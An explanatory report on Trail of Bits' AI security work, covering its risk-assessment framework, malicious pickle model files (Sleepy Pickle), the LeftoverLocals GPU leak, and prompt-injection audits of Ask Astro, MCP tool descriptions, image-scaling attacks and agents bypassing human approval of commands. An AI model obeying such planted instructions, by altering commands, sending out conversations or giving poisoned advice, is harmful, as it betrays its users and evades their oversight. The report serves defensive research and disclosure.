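# Trail of Bits and the security auditing of machine learning systems

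## What is Trail of Bits, and what does it think an AI audit should test?

Trail of Bits is a New York security firm that examines other organizations' software for flaws, publishes research on them and releases free tools for finding more. Some of its work covers machine learning, meaning software that learns its behavior from data. The firm says three people founded it in 2012. Dan Guido, a co-founder, still runs it, and it has a staff of more than 140 engineers, according to AI Council's speaker profile, *Dan Guido*. The company profile at the start of *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023) lists Google, Microsoft, Zoom and HashiCorp among the firm's clients. Heidy Khlaaf, the engineer who then led the firm's AI practice, wrote the paper.

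Within a year of its founding, Trail of Bits won three research funding awards under Cyber Fast Track, a program of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. It then competed in DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge, a contest between cyber reasoning systems, which are programs that find and patch vulnerabilities without human help. In 2024 it entered a similar contest with a system called Buttercup.

Trail of Bits' core business is the security audit, a time-limited expert review of a system's design and code that ends in a report of its weaknesses. For example, a web shop's checkout page might accept any price the customer's browser sends. This is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. Many public vulnerabilities get an identifying CVE number. An auditor might suspect the flaw from the threat model, the written account of what needs protecting, from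 whom, and where an attacker could get in. The auditor could then buy a laptop for one dollar on a test copy of the shop as a proof of concept, a working demonstration that someone can use the flaw.

According to Trail of Bits' current service page, *AI/ML Security*, clients receive a severity, a difficulty and an exploit scenario for every finding, code that reproduces it, and a retest once they have patched. The page also lists four public AI assessments between March 2023 and September 2026, which took two to five person-weeks each and fourteen person-weeks in total. Assessments of that size find only a sample of a system's weaknesses, so a short list of findings does not prove that few exist.

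### PrivacyRaven

One of the firm's first machine learning tools was PrivacyRaven, a free Python library that Suha Hussain built as an intern. Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven Has Left the Nest* (2020) introduced it with the example of a hospital system that checks brain scans for bleeding and outputs only "yes" or "no". PrivacyRaven lets an engineer find out how much an attacker could learn from even such limited answers, by running attacks that use only the answers and never the model's internals or confidence scores.

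In model extraction, the attacker gathers or makes up inputs, collects the target's answers and trains a substitute model on the pairs. The attacker can then retrain the substitute on a chosen subset of the data. A thief who wants to stop paying for each query needs an accurate substitute, while someone preparing a further attack needs one that matches the target, errors included. The two measures can differ. In the announcement's sample output, the substitute is right 80% of the time but agrees with the target on 900 of 1,000 inputs.

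Membership inference is an attempt to learn whether a particular scan was in the training data, which would reveal that the person scanned had been a patient. PrivacyRaven extracts a substitute model, calculates how much an input can be changed before the answer flips, and uses the results to train a second network that separates members from non-members. Model inversion would go furthest, by rebuilding the training images. The 2020 release lacked it, and it was still in development in August 2021, when another intern wrote Trail of Bits' *PrivacyRaven* (2021). The firm advised anyone deploying such a model to release only labels, since every extra output makes these attacks easier.

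All of this is security in the ordinary sense, where an attacker tries to steal something. Fickling, a tool that inspects model files for malicious code, is part of the same work. The practice the firm opened in March 2023 addressed a wider problem, because many AI failures involve no attacker.

### Khlaaf's argument

The new practice worked on assurance, which means showing with evidence that a system is fit for use. In the launch post, Trail of Bits' *We need a new way to measure AI security*, the firm said that traditional risk measures suited AI poorly and promised a new framework and benchmarks for cybersecurity. Khlaaf, who led the team, came from safety engineering and had audited systems ranging from drones to nuclear plants. She had also led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's code-writing model Codex, according to AI Now Institute's *Heidy Khlaaf*. Her paper for the firm is dated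 March 7, 2023, and she was still there in a TechCrunch profile of March 10, 2024, which is summarized in Best of AI's *Women in AI* (2024). By 2025 she was chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, according to the institute's *AI Now Chief AI Scientist Dr. Heidy Khlaaf Included on TIME 100* (2025).

Khlaaf distinguishes value alignment from safety. Value alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behavior match human values. She treats it as a requirement, the engineering term for a statement of what a system should do for the people who want it. Safety means that the system does not harm the people, property or natural world around it. A system can meet all its requirements and still do harm, because what people want it to do may itself be harmful. For example, a car that reaches the right address at the speed its owner chose has done what its owner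 wanted, even if it hit a cyclist on the way. Khlaaf charges that developers who equate alignment with safety have excused themselves from asking whom their product harms when it works as intended.

Alignment researchers could answer that avoiding such harm is what they mean by human values. Khlaaf anticipates this and replies that complex systems cause unforeseen harms even when the specification is well meant, so someone still has to do a separate risk assessment. That seems right, but Khlaaf also denies that alignment is part of safety at all, which goes too far. Her own account of safety includes failures that arise in attempting to meet a system's intent, and much alignment research is about those failures.

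Khlaaf also distinguishes safety, which protects the world from the system, from security, which protects the system from attackers. An auditor needs different methods for each, because a threat model will not reveal a harm that no attacker causes. Khlaaf therefore objects to "bias bounties" that use security scoring systems to rank social harms. In security, a "red team" stages an attack to test whether an organization can detect it and respond. She also objects to the AI industry's use of "red teaming" to mean coaxing a model into harmful output, which she would call boundary or stress testing. She considers a threat one kind of hazard, so a safety assessment can include a threat model. This is a notable position for a security company to publish, because it makes the firm's main business one part of safety assessment.

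Hardware engineers use techniques such as failure modes and effects analysis, in which they record how each part of a machine could fail and what would follow. This works for parts that fail at random and at measurable rates. Software failures come from design faults, such as two threads of a program wrongly writing to the same variable at the same moment. These faults are present in every copy, and only a change of design removes them. Safety engineers compensate by building critical software with increasingly strict methods, including formal verification, which is mathematical proof that code does what its specification demands. These methods are less effective for machine learning, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

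### One assessment for each use

An auditor of a machine learning system therefore can't measure a failure rate or infer the system's behavior from its design. Khlaaf proposes narrowing the question with an operational design domain (ODD), the specific conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. The idea comes from self-driving cars, where approval for a highway in clear weather doesn't extend to city streets in snow. Khlaaf applies it to AI in general and sorts the conditions into five categories. An assessor works through the categories for one use at a time and records each hazard.

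Khlaaf's sample entry concerns an image classifier for skin cancer. The training data underrepresent some groups, and when someone uses the classifier on non-white skin, the likely effect is a missed cancer. If a hospital used a language model to turn doctors' notes into discharge instructions in the patient's own language, the hazard would be a wrong dose in those instructions.

| Category | What it covers | Entry for the hospital |
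|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use; Khlaaf lists 17, from law to human health | Human health |
| Users | Everyone who runs, checks, supplies data to or is subject to the system | The patient who reads the text; the nurse who approves it |
| Vector | Where the hazard arises: physical equipment, data, model, software, interface or deployment | Training data with few medical texts in that language |
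| Protected characteristics | Traits such as race, age, disability or language | Language |
| Assets | What the organization must protect, such as data, money or staff | The medication record |

The assessor then rates the hazard's severity from 1 (catastrophic, which includes death) to 4 (minor) and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf defines risk as probability times severity, though in practice the assessor looks it up in a grid. The skin cancer entry gets 2B, critical and probable. The hospital's wrong dose might get 1C, possibly fatal and occasional. If the hospital then has ordinary software copy the dose from the prescription, so that the model writes only the text around it, the assessor rates the hazard again, perhaps at 1E. The cycle repeats until no unacceptable risk remains. The same model might get a number wrong just as often when writing product descriptions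 for the hospital gift shop, but there the hazard might rate 4C, so no single score for the model could cover both jobs.

The letter for likelihood is the weak part of the index. Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood outside the paper's scope and calls it an open problem for AI systems, so the C in the hospital example is somebody's judgment. She faults security scoring systems for being subjective, but her own index is open to the same criticism until someone can measure these frequencies. The five categories are more useful, because they make the assessor look in places where nobody had thought to look.

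### What the firm told the government

In June 2023 the firm took these ideas to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that was collecting views on AI accountability. In *Trail of Bits's Response to NTIA AI Accountability RFC*, Khlaaf objected to the agency's definition of an audit as a check of performance against accepted benchmarks, and wrote that an audit should test verifiable claims. A month later, in *Trail of Bits's Response to OSTP National Priorities for AI RFI*, Brown and Khlaaf told the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) that a claim must also be precise enough to be falsifiable. For example, an auditor could test, and possibly disprove, the claim that nurses who use a model send out fewer dosing errors than nurses who do not. The model's score of 90% on a medical exam would be a benchmark result,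 which might be one piece of evidence for that claim.

Khlaaf recommended presenting such claims as a safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe for a stated purpose. US regulators already require one from makers of infusion pumps. She wanted independent assessors to examine the claims, and legislatures and regulators to help decide how much risk is acceptable, since otherwise the developers' own thresholds would apply by default. She thought AI systems should mostly follow the rules of the sector where they operate. She considered a general license for AI overreach, but thought a license made sense for safety-critical uses.

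Her case against general licensing is in tension with the March paper. In the comments she holds that AI systems have no unique software components that would justify a special scheme, and that developers build them by the same mechanisms as other software. In the paper she explains at length why the usual ways of checking software do not carry over to models. One can hold both views, because a system can be hard to verify without needing a new licensing office, but the case against licensing does not follow from how AI is built. Trail of Bits also sells independent audits, so it has an interest in recommending them. NTIA's Travis Hall told a federal advisory committee in July 2023 that other commenters agreed in rejecting one-size-fits-all regulation but disagreed about mandatory audits, according to the CFTC's *Minutes of the July 18, 2023 Meeting* (2023).

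Guido spoke at the same meeting, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) had called on technology in finance. Guido (2023) wrote afterwards, in *How AI will affect cybersecurity*, that systematic measurement was missing: benchmarks that compare AI with existing security tools and human experts, and taxonomies that link each advance to the opportunities and risks it brings. He doubted that restricting access to models would help, because capable open ones were already in circulation. His request for benchmarks is more compatible with Khlaaf's advice than it sounds, because Khlaaf objected to them as the standard an audit applies, while Guido wanted them as a source of facts about what attackers could now do. Brown and Khlaaf also asked the White House for this kind of measurement that month. They judged language models poorly suited to finding new vulnerabilities, but this was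 no longer true of later models.

In *Our response to the US Army’s RFI on developing AIBOM tools* (February 2024), Trail of Bits welcomed the Army's idea of an "AI bill of materials" but argued that it could not replace an audit. This bill would list the software behind a model, describe the model and its training data, and trace where the data came from. An attacker who controls only the order in which a model receives its training data may be able to corrupt the model, and an inventory of the data would not reveal the attack. The Army's plan also left out hardware, although the firm's LeftoverLocals research had recently shown that graphics chips can leak data. Nobody had a sound database of AI vulnerabilities to check the list against, either.

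The Army dropped the plan within months, for a different reason. According to Breaking Defense's *‘AI-BOM’ bombs*, companies feared for their intellectual property, and officials settled for a short summary card that one of them compared to a baseball card. Work on the idea continued elsewhere. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes an AI extension to SPDX, a standard format for listing software components.

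The firm's other submissions, to the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber director, covered secure design and open-source software. The broad view it gave NTIA has since become common. The standards agency NIST gathered comments on the security of AI agents, which are language models that can act through connected tools. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) found wide agreement that established security principles still apply to agents but need adapting.

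### Models with no fixed use

The ODD is hard to apply to general-purpose models because Khlaaf calls for a separate risk assessment for each intended use, and the maker of a popular chatbot cannot list all the uses, let alone assess them. Khlaaf also asks assessors to go through every category and subcategory and consider how they interact. Even for a single application, the main entries in the other four lists (8 kinds of user, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 assets) allow 6,384 combinations. Across all 17 applications, there are more than 108,000. Assessors would have to work out which of these matter, though most would be trivial or empty.

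Khlaaf defends her position by analogy with aviation, where regulators certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, not a generic vehicle. She argues that it would be unproductive to insist on evaluating a model for every conceivable task before assessing its actual uses. This is a good answer for a hospital or a bank, which knows what it is using the model for, but it is much less helpful to the model's maker. Engineers can prevent a car's autopilot from engaging off the highway, but a chatbot often cannot reliably determine whether a nurse or a patient typed the question. Some dangers are also present in every product that uses the model. For example, a model that can write working attack code may do so inside a homework app.

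The firm's own work is consistent with this view. In 2023 it built a framework for the UK government's AI Taskforce to measure how much offensive hacking ability language models have, according to slides that Trail of Bits prepared for the US intelligence research agency IARPA. Such a test examines the model itself, before anyone has chosen a product to put it in. Brown and Khlaaf conceded that this order "may seem counterintuitive". Their reason was that a risk assessor normally starts with some knowledge of what a system can do and how it fails, and for language models that knowledge was still incomplete. The firm now sells both ODD analysis and capability evaluation. ODD analysis is probably the right service for organizations that deploy a model, and capability evaluation for the companies that make one.

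Those companies now face outside audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, as Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That commitment is voluntary, but an Illinois law of July 2026 will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The White House's minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled which claims they should test.

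## What has it found in model files, machine learning code and graphics processors?

Many of the flaws that Trail of Bits has found in AI systems are in the file that stores the model, the code around it or the chip that runs it, rather than in what the model has learned. Khlaaf's assurance practice began by asking what the model was for, but an auditor can look for these flaws without asking that first.

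### Pickle files

A trained model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights. To share a model, developers save its weights to a file, and many use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file is a small program that Python runs to rebuild the saved object when someone loads the file. One instruction, GLOBAL, can fetch almost any Python function, and another, REDUCE, runs that function on inputs supplied in the file. The file's author can therefore run code on the computer of anyone who loads it.

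Trail of Bits' *Never a dill moment* (2021) illustrated this with a file that held a short list. The firm's engineers injected code into the file, and anyone who then loaded it got the same list but also saw "Hello World!" on the screen. They also injected harmful code into a model made with PyTorch, a widely used machine learning framework. Loading that model listed the files in the current folder and sent them to a remote server.

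The post also introduced Fickling, a free tool that translates a pickle file back into readable Python without running it. For the altered list, it produced two lines:

```
_var0 = eval('print("Hello World!")')
result = [1, '2', {3: 4}]
```

The first line is the injected code. It calls `eval`, which runs any text as code. A file that only stores a list doesn't need `eval`. The second line rebuilds the list.

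Trail of Bits reported its concerns to PyTorch's maintainers in January 2021. They replied that they would consider adding warnings, but that users were responsible for checking where a model came from. PyTorch later added a restricted loader, which refuses functions outside a short list, and made it the default from version 2.6. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that 219 of 1,426 popular repositories offering only pickle files had at least one model that this loader would refuse. The text-analysis library flair turns the loader off so that its models will load.

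Pickle seems to be getting less common among new models. Kellas and colleagues found it in 44.9% of popular repositories on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports it in 9.3% of popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The first figure includes older repositories, so the difference between the two doesn't show how fast pickle's use is declining. The most popular of the newer pickle models still gets 7.2 million downloads a month.

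### Fickling's list of safe functions

Hugging Face scans the pickle files that people upload. Such scanners mostly look for functions on a list of known dangerous ones. Trail of Bits' *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) argued that such a list can never be complete, because it would have to cover almost every Python library. To demonstrate this, the firm uploaded a file that would load an attacker's model in place of the real one, and the scanners did not flag it.

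Fickling's 2025 scanner has a list of functions known to be safe and stops the load if the file uses anything else. A function qualifies only if it cannot run code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other functions or load further saved objects. The engineers compiled the list from 3,000 files in the most popular Hugging Face repositories, after noticing that most models use the same few functions.

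In the firm's own benchmark, the scanner caught 100% of malicious files and passed 99% of clean ones. The test was fairly easy, because the clean files came from the same site as the files used to build the list, and the firm made the malicious ones by injecting code into clean files. The 100% is still plausible, because the scanner only has to spot an unfamiliar function, not recognize an attack. The 99% would probably be lower for models that use unusual libraries.

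Qin and colleagues got a very different result when they ran Fickling on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. It flagged 99.5% of the harmless models it could read. It missed 1.2% of the malicious ones, or one file, and could not read nine others. They probably tested a different part of the tool from the 2025 scanner. They blame the false alarms on a default list that permits only a few built-in functions, whereas the 2025 scanner's list covers common machine learning libraries. Users must turn that scanner on separately, according to PyPI's *Fickling*, the tool's page on Python's public package index.

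A fixed list also can't account for a function that is harmless in one model and dangerous in another. Many image-recognition models are rebuilt using `getattr`, which looks up part of an object, but an attacker can use it too. Qin and colleagues' own scanner, DITTO, records what a file would do with each suspicious function and uses a language model to check whether that looks normal. It wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless models and missed none of the malicious ones, though the same team had assembled the benchmark. The results depended heavily on the choice of language model. With the small GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models.

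Fickling has also had security flaws. The vulnerability tracker vuln.today lists 11 from December 2025 to October 2026 on its page *Fickling*. Most of the early ones were gaps in an older list of dangerous modules that Fickling's general safety check still used. Before version 0.1.6, for example, a malicious file could start another program through Python's `pty` module, and Fickling would still rate it "likely safe". GitLab's *CVE-2026-22609* (2026) describes several more modules missing from the list, which the firm addressed in version 0.1.7. These gaps are good evidence for the firm's own argument against such lists.

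A flaw disclosed in July 2026 disabled Fickling's check against a list of safe functions. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2150* (2026), two of Fickling's checks worked correctly alone but shared a record of the functions they had already reported. The first check entered every function in the record, safe or not. The second skipped anything already in the record, so it never compared any function with the safe list. The flaw got a severity score of 9.8 out of 10 because Fickling's `load` command opens any file that passes the checks. Trail of Bits fixed it in version 0.1.12.

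Two more bypasses became public on October 30, 2026. One arose because Fickling treated some functions as safe just because they belonged to Python's standard library. Version 0.1.13 came out four days later, but its PyPI page does not list the flaws it fixes. The published descriptions of all 11 bypasses concern the general checks, and none mentions the separate scanner from 2025.

### Sleepy Pickle

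Trail of Bits' *Exploiting ML models with pickle file attacks* (2024) describes Sleepy Pickle, a technique that targets the people who use a model, whereas malicious pickle files usually target the computer that loads them. The attacker hides code in the model's file. When a company loads the file, the code alters the model, and the company unknowingly offers the altered version to its customers. Dark Reading's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models* reported a demonstration in which the model advised people with flu to drink bleach.

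This limits what isolation can do. If a hospital loaded such a file on an isolated machine, the code could not reach the hospital's records, but the advice about bleach would still reach patients because the model's answers have to leave the machine to be useful. Testing might also miss the problem. The firm pointed out in 2021 that code in a pickle file could first check the time of day, the system's language or its network address, and change the model only on some machines.

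In the second part of the 2024 post, Trail of Bits described a variant called Sticky Pickle, which copies its code into later versions of the model and disguises the code to evade scanners. A company that downloaded an infected model, trained it further and published the result could pass the attack on.

Attackers do use pickle files. Kellas and colleagues cite malicious models on Hugging Face that stole passwords or gave attackers remote access to the victim's machine. But malicious models seem to be rare among popular ones. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labeled unsafe and 685 for which it had no scan result, and found all 706 harmless.

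### Safer formats and signatures

Trail of Bits' main advice since 2021 has been to avoid pickle altogether. Kellas et al. and Qin et al. describe the risks of the main formats.

| Format | What a file can contain | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Calls to almost any Python function | Attackers use it to run code |
| TorchScript, HDF5 | Code or callbacks that run on loading | Can run an attacker's code |
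| ONNX, TensorFlow SavedModel | A wider range of operations than weights need | Open to abuse in some settings, with no known attacks |
| GGUF | Data in a fixed layout | Much lower than pickle |
| Safetensors | Weights only | Much lower than pickle |

Other kinds of file can also contain pickle data. PyPI lists eight PyTorch file formats that Fickling recognizes, and seven of them contain it. This variety is a risk because a scanner and a framework may read the same file differently. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners, including Fickling, on seven malicious files packaged so that a framework would find the pickle program inside but a scanner might not. None of the scanners could scan any of the files.

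Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a replacement for pickle. Together with the AI company Stability AI and the research group EleutherAI, it ordered an outside audit of the library, according to EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) names EleutherAI as the client. Two consultants examined the code from March 20 to 24, 2023. Their report also reviews the fixes that followed and has an appendix on polyglots, files that are valid in more than one format. The three organizations saw the results as a reason to move toward safetensors as their default.

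A week's audit by two people is a modest basis for making safetensors a default, but the format's main protection is that its files hold only weights, so Python has no code to run. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) found that developers were adopting the format but encountered loading errors and models that performed worse after conversion. Many repositories also keep the old pickle file next to the new one, so a user may still load the pickle by mistake. The format does not make the weights trustworthy either, since someone could train a model to recommend bleach and publish it as a safetensors file.

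Signatures address a different problem, which is knowing where a file came from. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it, and anyone who downloads the file can check that it came from that publisher and that nobody has changed it since. Trail of Bits has worked on signing with Google and the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group. In 2025 its engineers also contributed to a monitoring tool for Sigstore, a free service for signing software.

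A valid signature proves a file's origin and integrity, but not that the file is harmless. PyPI verified the origin of Fickling 0.1.13, but that check could not have revealed a bug like the one that disabled Fickling's safe list. Similarly, a lab that retrained a model without knowing it was infected with Sticky Pickle, and then signed the result, would be signing the attacker's code along with its own.

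### YOLOv7 and other machine learning code

Researchers often write code on the assumption that whoever runs it also supplies its inputs. Problems can arise when someone else supplies them, as in YOLOv7, a popular open-source computer vision framework. Trail of Bits' *YOLOv7* (2023) lists 12 issues, five of them high-severity, found in four person-weeks of work. The firm announced 11 vulnerabilities, presumably leaving out the one issue it rated informational.

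Two of the high-severity findings concern the pickle files that YOLOv7 used throughout to store and load its models, because an untrusted model could run code. Two more are command injections, in which an attacker slips an extra command into text that a program passes to the operating system. For example, if a program builds a command out of a file's name, someone could name a photo so that processing it also deletes a folder. The fifth is a settings file that could run code when YOLOv7 read it. The low-severity issues included downloads over an unencrypted connection and a function that fetched and unzipped files from any web address.

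Trail of Bits said that the flaws could let an attacker run code remotely, crash the system or make a model behave differently in different contexts. For example, a security camera might detect people during testing but miss them once installed. None of these mistakes is unique to machine learning. They matter little on a researcher's laptop but become serious when a company builds the code into a product and lets strangers upload files to it. Some are easy to search for automatically. Before the review, the firm had published 11 rules for Semgrep, a code-scanning tool, that catch misuse of machine learning libraries.

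Production software has ordinary flaws of this kind too. During a routine training exercise, an engineer in their first month at the firm found two memory corruption bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server, a program that companies use to run models for their customers. An attacker could reach both bugs over a network.

### LeftoverLocals

The hardware had a simpler flaw. A graphics processor, or GPU, has many compute units, each with a small, fast local memory shared by threads working together. Programs copy numbers they need repeatedly into this memory. On some GPUs, nothing cleared it when a program finished, so the next program could read the data left there, even if that data belonged to another user.

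Tyler Sorensen, a professor who also worked on the firm's AI assurance team, discovered the flaw, and Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* made it public in January 2024 as CVE-2023-4969. The test uses two short programs. The first fills local memory with a marker value, such as 123. The second, which can be under ten lines long, sets aside local memory and copies out its contents without writing to it first. If the marker appears in the copy, the GPU has the flaw. The team tested 11 devices from seven vendors and saw the leak on devices from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm.

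An AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, and it leaked about 5.5 MB per GPU invocation. A model with 7 billion parameters has roughly 33 layers, so the leak totals about 181 MB per query.

To eavesdrop on someone's chat with a language model, the attacker first collects fragments of the model's weights. If the model is openly available, the fragments are enough to identify it, and the attacker can download a copy. The attacker then waits for the victim's model to run its last layer, which turns a short list of numbers into the next piece of the answer. The list takes up only about 4 KB, so it fits in local memory and the attacker gets all of it. Running it through the last layer of the downloaded copy gives the text the victim is about to see. In the demonstration, this recovered the answer with a few errors, such as "Facebook" in a text that mentioned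 other technology companies.

For the demonstration, the engineers replaced one calculation in llama.cpp, the program running the model, with a more conventional version that was easier to spy on. They wrote that a more complex method would work without this change, but did not demonstrate it.

The attacker must also be running a program on the same GPU while the victim is using it. Cloud companies seldom let customers share a GPU in a way that would allow this. On phones, the engineers could not keep the listening program running in the background, and the web browser tools they tried returned only zeros. The leak did work on Linux servers with several users, including between Docker containers, which are meant to keep programs apart. An attack between two research groups sharing a university server would be more realistic than one between two customers of a large cloud provider.

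Trail of Bits worked through CERT/CC, a center that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, and gave the vendors 125 days to respond before publishing. Apple first replied three days before the deadline.

| Vendor | Affected? | Response |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | Optional protection from May 2024 |
| Apple | Yes | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips; an older iPad Air appeared patched in January 2024, but an M2 MacBook Air did not |
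| Qualcomm | Yes | Firmware patch for some devices by January 2024 |
| Imagination | Some devices, according to Google | Fix released to customers in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA, Arm | No, according to both companies | None needed |
| Intel | Not in the firm's tests | No reply to the firm |

Users of AMD hardware waited a long time for a fix. In July 2024, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still listed every Ubuntu release on the page as vulnerable, with the fix deferred. The Windows driver for the card used in the demonstration came out in June 2025, nearly 21 months after AMD had acknowledged the report. When AMD last revised its *GPU Memory Leaks*, in July 2025, it was still aiming for October 2025 for some older cards.

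AMD's protection is a new operating mode that clears memory between programs and stops them from running on the GPU in parallel. The mode slows the GPU when several programs would otherwise run at once, so AMD left it off by default, and administrators have to turn it on after installing the new driver.

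## What has it found in chatbots, browsers and coding agents built on language models?

Products that use language models can have the same flaws in their files, code and chips as other AI systems, but they also have one that comes from the model itself. The model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any document it needs to read as one stream of text, and it has no reliable way to tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to work on.

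An attacker can therefore plant text in the material that the model may follow as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. Suppose a traveler asks an assistant to summarize a hotel's reviews, and one reviewer has written that AI assistants must recommend the hotel across the street. A human reader would ignore this, but the assistant might recommend the other hotel. The damage could be much greater if the assistant were an agent that could also read the traveler's email.

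### Ask Astro

Ask Astro is an open-source chatbot that gives technical support for Astronomer, a tool for managing data workflows. It copies official documentation, GitHub discussions and Stack Overflow threads into a database. Before each answer, it looks up relevant documents there and gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* (2024) reports four flaws. This was the firm's second audit of an open-source AI project, after YOLOv7.

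| Finding | Severity | Where the flaw came from | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stays in the database after its author deletes the original | High | Retrieval design | The firm recommended automatic deletion and human review |
| Commenters could hide or forge GitHub discussions | Low | Text-processing bugs and retrieval design | Fix in Ask Astro |
| A crafted question could fetch documents from another collection | Medium | Ordinary bug in the database's Python library | Fix in the library |
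| A user could make the model write too much text when rewording a question | Low | Prompt injection | Astronomer said it limits request rates in production |

The most serious flaw came from the retrieval design. An attacker could post a false discussion just before Ask Astro collected new documents and delete it right afterwards. Forum moderators might never see it, but the chatbot would keep using it. Trail of Bits attributed this mainly to Ask Astro being a teaching example, which would not normally have a company's moderation processes. But the firm had chosen Ask Astro partly because other developers were likely to copy it, and they could copy this flaw too.

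Two bugs affected GitHub discussions. One let a commenter hide earlier comments from the chatbot. The other let a commenter fake a whole new discussion, including its authors' names, because Ask Astro joined documents without a reliable boundary between them. Giving more weight to comments from Astronomer's staff would not have helped, because an attacker could forge those too.

The database flaw was an ordinary bug. A library mishandled some quotation marks, so the database could read part of a user's question as a command. This mattered only if a company kept private documents in the same database as public ones. The programmers could fix it because a database language has exact rules for marking text as data. Prompt injection involves the same confusion between instructions and data, but nobody has found an equally dependable rule for language models.

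The prompt injection finding got a low rating because the model used the reworded questions only to search for documents. An attacker could run up costs this way but could not produce a false answer. The firm also used results from the theory of computation to argue that no automatic filter can catch every malicious prompt or misleading document. A filter that catches only some of them could still be useful.

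### The Model Context Protocol

In 2025 the firm studied the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. A program called an MCP server provides tools, such as calendar search. When an application connects to a server, it requests descriptions of the server's tools and adds them to the model's context, so the model has a list of what it can use.

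MCP's two main protections are that an application should get the user's consent before calling a tool and should keep servers separate from each other. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) pointed out that a server's tool descriptions reach the model as soon as the application connects, so a hostile server can put instructions in them and influence the model before anyone calls a tool. The firm named this "line jumping", and other researchers call it tool poisoning.

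In the demonstration, a tool description included an instruction to add text to computer commands and presented this as a normal requirement of the user's system. The added text would have opened the user's files to every account on the computer. The models and applications the firm tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction when they used other tools. Separating the servers did not help, because the model carried the instruction from one to another. A user might notice the added text before approving a command, but people often ask an assistant about commands they do not understand, and some coding tools can run commands without approval.

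Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) described a second attack, in which the model sends the whole conversation to the hostile server when the user types "thank you". The trigger could instead be, for example, any number formatted like a bank account number. This attack does have to call the hostile tool, so the consent rule could stop it if the user read the request carefully.

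Neither post gives a success rate. Radosevich and Halloran (2025) found similar problems in *MCP Safety Audit*, where they got leading models to compromise a developer's computer through MCP tools.

Trail of Bits also found a security problem in MCP tools that was unrelated to how models read text. Many MCP servers need API keys, which work like passwords for other online services. *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) found that many MCP tools kept these keys in unencrypted files. On macOS, every account on the computer could read Claude Desktop's settings file, which might contain API keys. The coding tools Cursor and Windsurf stored conversation logs the same way, including any keys that users had typed into the chat. The firm recommended short-lived credentials with narrow permissions, or the encrypted storage that operating systems already provide.

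Trend Micro's *Beware of MCP Hardcoded Credentials* suggests that the problem is widespread. Of 19,402 MCP servers, 48% came with advice to pass keys through a type of settings file that Trend Micro considers unsafe. The figure does not measure how often keys were stolen.

### A wrapper for MCP

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduced mcp-context-protector, a free program that sits between an application and an MCP server. It blocks a new server until the user has read and approved its instructions and tool descriptions. If a tool's description changes later, the program blocks that tool, and if the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. A one-time scan at installation would miss a server that became hostile in a later update.

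Users can also have a separate detection program scan the tools' responses, and the wrapper withholds suspicious ones until the user reviews them. Another option reveals control characters that an attacker could use to hide text in a terminal window.

The firm acknowledges that the wrapper cannot see the full conversation, so it cannot check whether a tool call fits what the user asked for. The firm also acknowledges that if servers change often, users may tire of reviewing them and miss an attack, so it suggests that an organization's security engineers do the reviewing. The second limit is serious, because the firm had called human approval a rubber stamp in its own research. The wrapper is still better than having users approve each command, because they can read a description once, before it has influenced the model.

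The firm's work on coding assistants gives more reason to doubt human approval as a safeguard. In 2025 its engineers wrote a prompt injection exploit for GitHub's Copilot agent, designed to be reliable and hard to notice. Trail of Bits also bypassed human approval for system commands in three agent platforms.

### Image scaling

Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) hid prompt injections in pictures that looked ordinary to users, even on careful inspection. The attack works because many products shrink large images before passing them to a model, and text that is invisible at full size can appear in the smaller version.

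A shrinking program calculates each new pixel from a group of old ones. Bicubic interpolation, a common method, uses 16 pixels and gives some more weight than others. An attacker can adjust the pixels with the most weight in a dark part of the picture, where the changes are hard to see. In the small version, the background turns red, and black text stands out against it. Products use different shrinking methods, so the engineers first sent test patterns to find out which one each used. They also released Anamorpher, a free tool for making and studying such images.

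The attack worked on the command-line tool, web interface and API for Google's Gemini, as well as on Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an AI assistant from another company. Vertex AI Studio showed users the full-size picture instead of the version the model received.

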